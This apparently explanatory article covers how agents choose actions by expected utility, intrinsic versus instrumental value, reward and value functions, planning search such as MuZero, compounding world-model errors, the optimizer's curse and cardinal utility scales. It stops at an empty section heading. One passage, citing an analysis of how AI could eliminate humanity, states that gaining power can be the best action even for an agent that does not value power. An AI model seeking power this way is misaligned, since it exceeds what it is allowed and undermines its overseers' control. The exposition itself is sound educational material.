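# How artificial agents choose actions by expected outcomes, and how they represent intrinsic and instrumental value

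## The parts of an agent that chooses by expected outcomes

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in information about its situation and acts on it, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot, or a person. An agent can choose by predicting the outcomes of each course of action, ranking those outcomes, and taking the course with the best outcome on average. Such an agent values some things for themselves (intrinsic value) and others only for what they lead to (instrumental value).

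People choose actions by their expected outcomes all day, without needing a theory to do so. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, describes someone who wants chocolate and pockets the car keys to drive to a supermarket that sells it. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, the person takes the keys back out. Yudkowsky had noticed that the same people get confused when they discuss goals in the abstract, so he reduced the scheme to a form simple enough to make the confusions visible.

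### Four abilities and four formal parts

Choosing by expected outcomes takes four abilities. The agent has to predict which outcomes follow from which actions, which it does with its world model. It also has to rank outcomes from worse to better, search its available actions for those that lead to high-ranking outcomes, and output the action it finds. A weather service has only the first ability. It predicts rain but does not rank rain above or below sunshine, so the forecast alone leads to no action.

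Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that it is easy to assume an agent has these abilities without checking. For example, a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that ranks outcomes only by how many paperclips they contain, would try to make itself more intelligent only if it could foresee that more intelligence means more paperclips, and only if that forecast determined what it did. The abilities also vary in breadth. A chess program that looks many moves ahead has all four, but only for positions on a board. A person can follow a single chain of consequences from a chess move to winning a tournament, then to the prize money, a rented car and a carton of milk.

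Yudkowsky's formal version also has four parts. There is a list of possible outcomes and a list of possible actions. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A conditional probability function gives the probability of each outcome if the agent takes a particular action. Searching and acting then amount to a procedure that runs over these parts. For each action $a$ the agent computes the expected utility,

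$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o),$$

where $o$ runs over the outcomes, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ given action $a$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

In his worked example, the agent's sister has pneumonia, and the agent can give her penicillin or withhold it. Her survival has utility 1 and her death has utility 0.

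| Action | Probability that she lives | Probability that she dies | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give penicillin | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |
| Withhold it | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 |

The agent gives the penicillin. With only two outcomes, the better action is always the one that makes survival likelier, whatever the exact utilities. With a third outcome, the exact utilities can matter, so an agent with uncertain forecasts needs a utility function and not just an order of preference. Suppose the pharmacy has no penicillin, and the agent must choose between a drug that saves the sister with probability 0.9 but leaves her deaf and a drug that saves her unharmed with probability 0.7. Two relatives may agree on the order (unharmed, deaf, dead) and still choose differently. On a scale where death is 0 and unharmed survival is 1, a relative who gives deaf survival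 a utility of 0.9 would choose the first drug, which has an expected utility of 0.81 against 0.70 for the second. A relative who gives it 0.5 would choose the second drug, because the first then has an expected utility of only 0.45.

Real plans have many steps. The formula can accommodate them if each "action" stands for a whole sequence, though the list of sequences then grows exponentially with the length of the plan, and practical agents need better ways to search. A fixed sequence also cannot react to surprises. A policy can: it is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways in which AI could destroy civilisation, states the criterion at this level:

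$$V_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}^{\pi}[U \mid h].$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, $h$ is the history so far, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model of the environment, and $U$ now gives a number to an entire course of events. The right-hand side is still a sum of utilities weighted by probabilities, so choosing a policy follows the same principle as choosing an action.

### Why choosing what one values is not selfishness

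Utility and expected utility are both numbers, and people confuse them in everyday English. Each outcome has a utility, and the agent combines these utilities with the outcomes' probabilities to calculate the expected utility of each action. This distinction refutes an old argument that everyone is ultimately selfish.

According to that argument, a mother who helps her son does it for the happiness of believing that he is well. An obvious counterexample is a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a lorry, since she gets no happiness from the act. The defender answers that she must still have valued that choice above the others, or she would not have made it.

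This answer switches from utility to expected utility. The original claim was that a mother ranks outcomes only by the states of her own mind, which is a claim about her utility function. The defender now claims only that she took the action that came out highest in expected utility when she deliberated. That is true of every agent built on the formula, whether a paperclip maximiser or a saint, so we can't learn from it what the agent wants. Yudkowsky jokes that a programming language that treated utility and expected utility as different types would reject the defender's answer as a type error.

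The original claim can be tested. An agent that ranks outcomes only by its own states of mind is indifferent between any two futures in which its mind is in the same state. A mother who chose this way would have no reason to prefer her son's safety to a perfect illusion of it, and she would choose the illusion if it came with a small added pleasure. Many parents would refuse the illusion even with the added pleasure.

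The argument is persuasive partly because every choice does depend on something in the chooser's head. To save her son, the mother has to imagine him saved, and the imagining is a state of her mind. But she imagines a living boy, and her action steers the world towards a future in which he is alive. To steer towards the imagining instead, she would need a utility function that gave high numbers to futures in which she imagines him safe. The formalism allows such an agent. Yudkowsky's reply therefore refutes the supposed proof that all people and machines must care only about their own inner states, but it leaves open whether some do.

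### Intrinsic and instrumental value

A natural first definition is that an agent values a thing instrumentally if it wants the thing only on condition that certain consequences follow, and intrinsically if it wants the thing whatever follows. By this definition, the agent values penicillin instrumentally, because it would try to stop the injection if it expected the injection to kill the sister.

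The second half of the definition fails. Suppose that saving the sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. The agent would grieve and withhold the penicillin. It therefore doesn't want her saved regardless of the consequences, so the definition would wrongly imply that the agent had only ever wanted her alive as a means to some further result.

We can fix this by defining an outcome to include everything the agent's ranking depends on. "The sister recovers and then the Earth is destroyed" is then a single outcome with a single utility. That utility can be a sum, such as +1 for her recovery and −1,000,000 for the loss of the Earth. The total is very low, so the agent tries to avoid this outcome. But her recovery still adds +1, so if the Earth will be lost either way, the agent prefers that she recover first.

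A thing has intrinsic value for an agent if its presence raises the utility of an outcome while everything else in the outcome stays fixed. This test is clearest when the utility function is a sum of separate terms. Many writers on AI call intrinsic value "terminal value". A thing has instrumental value if the agent expects it to bring about something else of value, or to make that more likely. Intrinsic value depends only on the utility function, while instrumental value also depends on the agent's probabilities, so it changes with the agent's beliefs. Someone who became convinced that penicillin causes pneumonia would stop wanting to give it, but would care about the sister just as much. Likewise, two people who disagree over whether a gun ban would raise or lower crime may share every intrinsic value and differ only about causes and effects.

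To compare actions $a$ and $b$ exactly, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* considers two policies. One takes $a$ now, the other takes $b$ now, and both then follow the same fixed rule. If the first policy has higher expected utility after counting the downsides of both actions, $a$ is the better choice by this criterion. Gaining power can therefore be the best action even for an agent whose utility function doesn't include power. The basic formula treats actions as leading directly to outcomes, so it doesn't cover how an agent works out these values through chains of intermediate events.

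An observer often can't tell from a single choice whether an agent values what it chose intrinsically or instrumentally. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she prefers their taste, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health.

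The usual argument that something must be valuable for itself is a regress. Helping people is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good because it pleases them, but these explanations must eventually stop at something that "just is" good, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) puts it. Monroe Beardsley, developing a theme from the pragmatist John Dewey, rejected this and held that all value is derivative. The dispute does not arise for an agent with an explicit utility function, because its designer has specified where the explanations stop.

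In *Terminal Value*, an entry in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek warn that the concept does not usefully apply to every AI, and that nobody knows whether humans have a clearly separate set of terminal values. They also say that the makers' purpose is not one of the system's own values, but their example blurs the two. A simple chess program tries to maximise the value of its pieces three turns ahead, which they describe as instrumental to an implicit terminal value of winning. If the program contains no representation of winning, though, maximising piece value is its terminal value, and winning is its programmers' goal.

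### How philosophers use the same words

Philosophers mostly ask what is good, while a designer asks what a given agent ranks highly. A paperclip maximiser places intrinsic value on paperclips whether or not paperclips are good. Philosophers also draw a distinction that AI writers usually ignore. Christine Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983) separates the contrast between ends and means from the contrast between goodness a thing has in itself and goodness it gets from elsewhere. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's *A Distinction in Value* (1999) defines final value as the value a thing has for its own sake, and intrinsic value as value that depends only on the thing's internal properties.

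The standard example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. Shelly Kagan suggested that the pen may be valuable for its own sake because of its history, so an identical pen from the same workshop would lack that value. *The pen, the dress, and the coat* (2016) argues that the famous examples cannot have final value at all. The dispute matters little for the design of agents, because a utility function over whole histories can assign a high number to the survival of the pen Lincoln used, and so can represent either kind of end. When applied to an artificial agent, "intrinsic value" normally means value as an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses the term this way, out of respect for tradition.

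"Consequentialism" also has two uses. In ethics, it is a family of moral theories. In a basic version, whether an action is right or wrong depends only on how the intrinsic value of its consequences compares with that of the alternatives. In writing on AI, a consequentialist is an agent that picks actions by forecasting their consequences and preferring some to others. An agent can fit either description without fitting the other. A chess program picks moves by forecasting and ranking their consequences, but it has no moral theory. Someone who thinks lying is wrong whatever the consequences still goes to the airport because they expect it to get them to Oxford. And a convinced utilitarian can keep promises out of habit, without forecasting anything.

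### Reward and value function

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical score as it can, has its own vocabulary for the two kinds of value. Reward is the number for the present state or step. In the standard reading it expresses intrinsic value. The value function gives the total reward that the agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows a certain policy. For a policy $\pi$ and a state $s$,

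$$V^{\pi}(s) = r(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi}(s')\right],$$

where $r(s)$ is the reward in $s$, $s'$ is the next state, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The first term is what the state is worth in itself and the second is what it is worth for what follows.

Suppose that queuing at the pharmacy has a reward of −1 and is certain to lead to the sister's recovery, which has a reward of 10, and that no rewards follow. Without discounting, the value of queuing is −1 + 10 = 9. Staying at home has a reward of 0 and leads to no later reward, so its value is 0. An agent that compares values therefore joins the queue, even though staying at home has the higher immediate reward. The word "value" can mislead here because the value function adds intrinsic and instrumental value together, so the 9 includes both the tedium of the queue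 and its usefulness. Marklund and colleagues also map terminal goals to reward and instrumental goals to the value function, but they use long-run average reward and count only each reward's difference from that average.

### Agents trained on outcomes and agents that predict them

Reward can also shape an agent only during training. All of the agent's behaviour may then result from past outcomes, even if it never predicts future ones. Arbital calls such systems pseudoconsequentialist. A rat that has learned a maze repeats the turns that led to food last time. A program that has learned the video game Pong may have no model of what happens when the paddle moves, and may only repeat what won before. Natural selection involves no prediction, but spiders spin webs that catch prey because the genes behind such webs spread. For such a system, there may be no answer to what it values intrinsically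 beyond a description of how it came about.

Trained habit and real prediction can look identical until the surroundings change. If a corridor in a maze is closed, a rat that runs on habit still heads for it, while an animal that consults a mental map can take another route. Natural selection showed the same lag when humans started using birth control. It had shaped human desires for an environment in which sex led to children, and it did not adjust them at once.

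The training method does not determine which kind of agent results. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The network had learned by reinforcement and had no component built to model the game. The researchers counted an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They trained simple classifiers to predict from the network's internal activity, for each square, where the agent would later step and which way it would push a box. These did far better than classifiers that used only the board. The decoded moves formed routes from boxes to targets, and the network replaced shorter routes that would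 not work with longer ones. The researchers could also steer the agent's behaviour by altering its internal plans. This is their strongest evidence, because altering a mere by-product of the computation would not have had that effect.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can reconstruct how an environment works from an agent's choices alone, provided the agent accepts goals made of several steps and achieves them nearly as often as the best possible agent would. Suppose a lever opens a gate with some unknown probability. The observer gives a robot a choice of two goals: press the red button and then see the gate open at most 30 times in 100 pulls, or press the blue button and then see it open more than 30 times. A competent robot presses the button for the likelier result. The observer varies the threshold until the robot switches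 buttons, then works out the probability from the threshold at which it switched.

The precision of the reconstruction depends on two numbers: the depth $n$ of the goals the agent can handle, meaning the number of subgoals in sequence, and its failure rate $\delta$ relative to the best possible agent. If $P$ is the true probability of some transition and $\hat{P}$ the reconstructed one, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

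If a transition has probability 0.5 and the agent has a failure rate of 0.1, we can estimate that probability to within about 0.075 from the agent's choices on goals of depth 101, and to within about 0.024 on goals of depth 1,001. But Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract a useful model from the choices of an agent that is good only at bringing about the very next state.

The original proof assumes a finite environment with unchanging rules, in which the agent sees everything, can reach any state from any other, and never randomises. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops the assumptions that the agent sees everything and never randomises, and shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

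In these proofs, "world model" means only an approximation of the probabilities that one state will follow another. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term for video generators and learned simulators, among other things. The theorem concerns what information an agent's behaviour carries, not how the agent produces that behaviour. A table that lists an action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem without predicting anything. Such a table would be impractical in any sizeable world, so broadly competent agents probably do some predicting when they choose. The direct evidence of prediction in Bush and colleagues' work comes from one small network on an 8-by-8 grid.

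## Predicting outcomes and searching over action sequences

An agent with a world model must choose which action sequences to simulate, because there are usually far too many to simulate them all.

### One planning cycle

Push-T is a simulated task on which researchers often test planning agents. A round pusher has to slide a T-shaped block across a flat surface into a target position. The agent receives an image of the scene as it is and an image of the scene as it should be. A typical agent then goes through these steps:

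1. It converts both images into lists of numbers, which describe the current state and the goal.
2. It generates candidate action sequences, each a series of movements of the pusher.
3. It uses its world model to predict the state in which each sequence would end.
4. It scores each sequence by how close the predicted end state is to the goal.
5. It carries out the first action, or the first few, of the best plan it has found.
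6. It takes a new image and starts again from the state it has actually reached.

Engineers call this loop model predictive control. The planners in these experiments predict a single outcome for each sequence, so a sequence's score is the utility of that outcome. If the model gives probabilities, an agent can simulate each sequence many times and average the utilities to approximate the expected utility.

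The agent usually repeats steps 2 to 4 in rounds before it moves. In the cross-entropy method, a common choice, it draws 300 random sequences, keeps the few with the best scores, and draws the next 300 close to those. After 30 rounds it has scored 9,000 sequences, which is often more than the task requires. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent solved 96% of the Push-T development problems with 9,000 sequences per plan and the same share with 2,400, although its movements differed. Across other models and tasks, the budget that sufficed ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the full one.

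Replanning in step 6 makes a large difference. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, ran 144 trials of a task in which the agent moves a ball through a maze. The agent succeeded in 91.0% of trials when it replanned as it went, compared with 77.1% when it made one plan and followed it to the end.

Scoring every possible sequence would take too long. With 10 possible actions at each of 10 steps, there are $10^{10}$, or 10 billion, sequences. A computer that scored a million sequences per second would need almost three hours to score them all, and an eleventh step would raise that to more than a day.

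### Plans that depend on what the agent sees

A policy, or branching plan, can be worth more than any fixed sequence of actions. For example, an agent faces two closed boxes, and a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be in either. The agent may open only one box, but it can look inside first, which reduces its return by 0.1.

| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Open the left box | 0.5 |
| Open the right box | 0.5 |
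| Look, then open the left box | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Look, then open the right box | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Look, then open the box with the prize | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |

No fixed sequence is worth more than 0.5. The plan worth 0.9 does better because its last act depends on what the agent saw.

The value of information is the amount by which an observation would raise the expected utility of the agent's best choice, before subtracting what the observation costs. If $x$ stands for what the agent might observe,

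$$VOI = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_a EU(a \mid x)\right] - \max_a EU(a).$$

In the box example, this is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The agent should therefore pay up to 0.5 to look, and at a price of 0.1 it gains 0.4.

Information has value only if it might change what the agent does. If the agent were 95% sure that the prize was in the left box, it could open that box for an expected utility of 0.95. Looking first would add only 0.05, which is less than the utility the agent loses by looking. An unreliable look is also worth less. If looking identified the correct box 80% of the time, it would be worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 in the original case.

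Replanning does not fully replace branching plans. Suppose an agent compares only fixed sequences, takes the first act of the best one, and then plans again. At the start, every sequence that begins with a look is worth 0.4, while opening a box immediately is worth 0.5, so the agent opens a box. It would have used the information well if it had been given it, but it never chooses to look. The Push-T planners share this weakness because they also compare fixed sequences and rely on replanning to correct them.

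Comparing branching plans directly is much harder, though. If each of the ten acts can be followed by one of two observations, a 10-step plan has to specify an act for 1,023 situations, so there are $10^{1023}$ such plans.

An agent can also gain information by thinking. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* applies this idea to the search itself. Examining another branch takes time and memory, so it is worthwhile only if the result could improve the choice enough to justify using them.

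### How planners cut the search

The simplest cut is a depth limit. The agent looks ahead $l$ steps and then adds an estimate $v$ of everything that comes afterwards:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{l-1} r_l + \gamma^{l} v.$$

Here $r_1$ to $r_l$ are the predicted rewards and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The estimate $v$ is a value function, without which the agent would ignore any rewards beyond the limit. For example, suppose an agent must choose between two roads, with a limit of two steps and no discounting. One road gives rewards of 3 and 3 and then nothing. The other gives 0 and 0 but leads to a place from which the agent can expect 10. If the agent counts only the two steps, it takes the first road for a total of 6. If it includes the estimate, it takes the second for an expected total of 10, though an inaccurate estimate could lead it to choose the worse road.

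A planner can also look further ahead along promising lines than along others. MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, uses learned estimates to do this. Its predecessor AlphaZero played Go, chess and the Japanese board game shogi at a superhuman level, but its programmers had to supply the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) removed that requirement in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. MuZero learns a model that predicts only what it needs for planning, without having to predict what the board or screen will look like: the reward for a move, the moves worth considering next, and the value of the resulting position.

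MuZero builds a tree of hypothetical moves, one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts at the present position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a new position. The learned model estimates the value of that position, and the program uses the estimate to update the average value of every move on the way there. At each position $s$ on the route, the program follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

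$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the move's average value so far, and $P$ is the weight the learned policy gave the move before any search. $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, and $N(s)$ is the total number of tries from that position. The factor $c$ starts at about 1.25 and grows very slowly.

The formula balances moves that have done well against moves that the search has tried less often. Suppose a position has two moves, which the search has tried 100 times in total. Move A has an average value of 0.6, a weight of 0.7 and 90 tries. Move B has an average value of 0.5, a weight of 0.3 and 10 tries. The formula gives A about 0.70 and B about 0.84, so the next simulation follows B even though A has the higher average. If B keeps doing poorly, its score falls as its count rises, and the search returns to A. When the simulations run out,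 the program favours the move it has tried most often.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi using 800 simulations per move, and set a new record for average scores across 57 Atari video games using 50 per move. The researchers trained the learned policy to imitate the results of the search, so training and search improved each other. By the end of training, MuZero played Atari well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the learned policy without looking ahead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, credits MuZero with influencing later work, including work on random environments and complicated sets of actions.

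A humanoid robot must choose a setting for every joint at once. With 20 joints and 11 possible settings for each, there are about $7 \times 10^{20}$ combinations at every step. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) describes a successor to MuZero that keeps a separate set of preferences for each joint and draws a small number of whole-body actions from them. A tree search scores these actions. The planner then shifts its preferences towards the highest-scoring action and draws again, keeping the best action found so far. In the developers' own comparison, this method had the best overall results on two sets of simulated control tasks.

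The learned model can be a program instead of a neural network. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had a language model translate a game's rules into a Python program. They tested the program against records of random play and had the language model correct any errors. The language model also wrote functions to estimate the value of a position, and the researchers chose among these by tournament. A tree search then used the program to select moves. The researchers tested this agent on ten games, four of them invented for the study. In nine of the ten, it matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that chose its moves directly.

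All these methods start from the present and work forwards. An agent can also work backwards, which Arbital calls backward chaining. It starts from the outcome it wants, asks what would bring that about, and repeats the question until it reaches something it can do now. To have bread by evening, someone needs dough in the oven by late afternoon, which requires dough that has risen, which requires yeast, so the first act is to buy yeast. This person never considers the thousands of things they could do that morning that are unrelated to bread. If only two of ten possible acts could bring about each required condition, working backwards through ten steps involves 1,024 chains, compared with 10 billion when searching forwards. The method is less helpful when almost anything could lead to the goal, or when the agent can't list what would.

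Intermediate goals shorten the search in a similar way. If an agent knows a state it should pass through after five of its 10 steps, it can search for each half separately. That means at most 200,000 sequences. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), researchers at Meta and several universities used one world model to predict in large strides and choose a subgoal, and another to plan the small movements that would reach it. They compared this agent with an ordinary planner on Push-T:

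| Steps between start and goal | Ordinary planner | Planner with subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 89% |
| 50 | 55% | 78% |
| 75 | 17% | 61% |

Subgoals also help when an agent must first move away from its goal to reach it. To move a cup, for example, a robot arm must often go to the cup before heading to the cup's destination. In trials on a real robot arm, the planner with subgoals picked up a cup and put it in place 70% of the time, while the ordinary planner never did.

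### Why agents need goals, and why goals are not enough

In *Evaluative Cognition*, the philosopher John Pollock argues that any agent in a realistic world needs goals to direct its search. He opposes an approach in which the agent assigns a value to every possible state of the world and then computes an optimal policy. Such an agent would not need goals, because the policy would already specify the best act in each state.

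Pollock objects that nobody could write such a policy down. If only 300 features of the world mattered to the agent's choices, and each had just two possible values, an optimal policy would have to distinguish $2^{300}$ states, or about $10^{90}$. The universe contains an estimated $10^{78}$ elementary particles. The real world has far more than 300 relevant features, and many of them vary continuously.

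The agent can't solve the problem by generating random plans and computing their expected utilities either, since almost all of them would be useless. Pollock proposes that the agent look for parts of the world it can change in ways that tend to improve the whole. Each such change becomes a goal, and the agent constructs plans to achieve it. The agent can presume that a plan that would achieve something valuable is worthwhile until it finds a reason to think otherwise. Goals in this account are a control structure that determines what the agent thinks about.

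The argument is strongest against a policy stored as a table. MuZero's learned policy can choose moves without a table entry for each position, because a neural network can treat similar positions alike. Pollock accepts that a usable policy must ignore most differences between states. But a learned policy is approximate and can take a lot of training. MuZero's main Atari results required 20 billion frames of play. Goals are therefore likely to matter most on tasks for which an agent has had no such training.

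An agent can use a goal to guide its search for plans, but it needs more than the goal to choose between them, because plans have side effects. Someone who wants a warm room could burn the furniture, and a search that checks only whether the room gets warm would count this as a success. The value of a goal can also depend on how the agent reaches it. In Pollock's example, an agent wants a dish of vanilla ice cream, and a friend offers to provide one if the agent first eats a dill pickle. The plan would achieve the goal, but ice cream is much less enjoyable after a pickle. If the ice cream is worth 5 alone and 1 after the pickle, and eating the pickle is worth −2, the plan has a value of −1, so the agent does better to decline.

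Plans also interfere with one another. A plan to drive to the station is worthless if the agent has also planned to lend out the car. Pollock concludes that an agent should judge a new plan by how it changes the expected value of all its plans together. To do this, the agent must store or compute numerical values for whole combinations of events.

### Errors that grow along a prediction

To predict 50 steps ahead, a world model usually predicts one step, uses the result as its new starting point, and repeats. Any error in one step becomes part of the input to the next.

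How fast errors build up depends on the environment as well as on the model. Suppose each step adds a new error of size $\epsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by $L$. After $n$ steps the total is

$$e_n = \epsilon\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1.1$, the error after 50 steps is about 11.6, over a thousand times the error of a single step. With $L = 0.9$, it never exceeds 0.1. Billiard balls are like the first case, since a small difference in angle grows with every collision. A marble in a bowl is like the second, since it settles at the bottom wherever it started.

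*SmallWorlds* (2025) compared how well four world models predict increasingly far ahead. MoSim was among the more accurate at short range, but its error then grew exponentially, while the errors of the other three changed less. On a task with a spinning object, the error even fell, probably because the object stopped and became easy to predict. A model's accuracy over one step is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead an agent can plan with it.

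*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes several remedies for compounding prediction errors. The agent can predict fewer steps ahead, or use several models and rely less on plans on which they disagree. It can also plan in larger steps, so that fewer predictions build on one another. Replanning after new observations helps too, because the agent then plans from the state it has actually reached instead of a predicted one.

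### Search that favours overestimated plans

A planner can choose badly even when its model is right on average. Some of the model's estimates will be too high and others too low, and the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate. The model is more likely to have overestimated the value of that plan than of the others.

Suppose an agent has a familiar plan worth 6, and its model estimates that value correctly. It can also consider unfamiliar plans that are each worth 5. The model is equally likely to rate each of these 7 or 3, so its estimates are correct on average. The agent takes the plan with the highest estimate, so it abandons the familiar plan as soon as it finds an unfamiliar one rated 7.

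| Unfamiliar plans considered | Chance that at least one is overrated | Average estimate for the chosen plan | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 6.875 | 5.125 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 6.999 | 5.001 |

As the agent searches more, the plan it chooses has a higher rating but a lower actual value. If the agent knew that unfamiliar plans are worth 5 on average and that its model is this unreliable about them, it could treat a rating of 7 as an expected value of 5 and keep the familiar plan.

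*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the effect in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. If three projects have equal value and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate exceeds the project's true value by 0.85 on average. This excess is smaller when the projects' true values differ. According to *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), it averages 0.54 when neighbouring projects differ in value by 1, and 0.21 when they differ by 2. The chance of picking the best project rises from 0.33 with equal values to 0.73 and 0.92 in those two cases. The original article gave the excess as only 0.22 and 0.05 because of an error in the simulation.

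A planner compares thousands of candidates, so the effect can be much larger. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Search or Scoring?* that if $N$ candidates are about equally good and the errors in their estimated values are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best-looking one appears better than it is by about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$. For 9,000 candidates, that is roughly $4.3\sigma$.

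Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, carried out a planner's current plan after every round of search and found that more search could make the plans worse. In one task, an agent had to get through a door between two rooms. The plan succeeded on 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Meanwhile, the outcomes that the model predicted kept improving. For some of the final plans, it predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but in the simulator the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall. The researchers traced these failures to position labels in the training data that did not match the images, which made the model wrong in places that the search then found.

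This problem is less severe for some planners. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of planner, model and task. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that some earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. More search can also help a lot. In Zhang and Li's experiments, a single plan for Push-T succeeded in 12.5% of trials after a small search and in 67.4% after a large one.

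Jia and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference. A planner may fail because it never tried a good plan, or because the model rated a bad plan above a good one. To find out which had happened, they had the planner's model score a plan known to work. In 17 of 20 failures on Push-T, the model rated the working plan above every recorded candidate, so the planner had not found it. *IMWM* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in a planner with perfect predictions, which missed the goal because its search was too small.

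On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, the model never ranked the known solution above the planner's candidates. The scoring rule worked well on images of what had really happened, giving a successful attempt a better score than a failed one 94% of the time. On the model's predictions of those images, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, and more search can't fix that. The researchers got better results by relying less on the model. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, averaging the 30 most relevant human or scripted demonstrations solved 127, while using the model to choose among demonstrations solved at most 87.

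When a planner does have to rely on its model, it can check plans against a measure that the search has not already optimised. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the movement between two successive states. They applied it to the states that the world model predicted for each candidate plan, and penalised plans whose movements did not match the inferred ones. In the two-room task, this raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 76% without changing the world model.

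## Ranking outcomes and storing intrinsic values

After predicting the outcome of each candidate plan, a planner must rank those outcomes. In Push-T, it can rank them by their distance from a goal image because the task has a single aim. An agent with many aims needs a ranking that covers every mixture of good and bad features it might bring about. If its predictions are uncertain, the ranking must also let it weigh a small chance of something very good against a large chance of something fairly good.

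### Orders and scales

An agent that knows for certain what outcome each action will have can choose between them using only a ranking of the outcomes from worst to best. The ranking must be complete, meaning that the agent can compare any two outcomes, and transitive, meaning that if it prefers C to B and B to A, it prefers C to A. An ordinal utility function represents such a ranking by giving higher numbers to better outcomes. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2 and 3 represent the same preferences as 1, 2 and 1,000.

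An agent can't weigh risks using numbers that only rank outcomes, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. A coin toss between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 has an average of 3, and a toss between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second toss's average to 5, which is higher than the first's.

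To choose between risky options, an agent needs cardinal utility, a scale on which the sizes of differences are meaningful, as on a thermometer. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to construct this scale from choices between lotteries. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer them either Bangkok for certain or a ticket that wins Cardiff with probability $p$ and Amsterdam otherwise, and we raise $p$ until they no longer mind which they get. If that happens at 0.75, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on their utility scale.

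The two ends of the scale can have any values, provided Cardiff's is higher:

| Option | Scale from 0 to 1 | Scale from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 1 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 4 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 5 |
| Even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam | 0.375 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 chance of Cardiff, otherwise Amsterdam | 0.4 | 2.6 |

Both scales rank the two gambles the same way. On both, the increase in value from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the increase from Bangkok to Cardiff. But "Bangkok is four times as good as Amsterdam" is true only on the second scale, so it isn't a fact about the traveller. We also can't use these scales to compare how much two travellers value a city. They might make identical choices even if one loves Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option.

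### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

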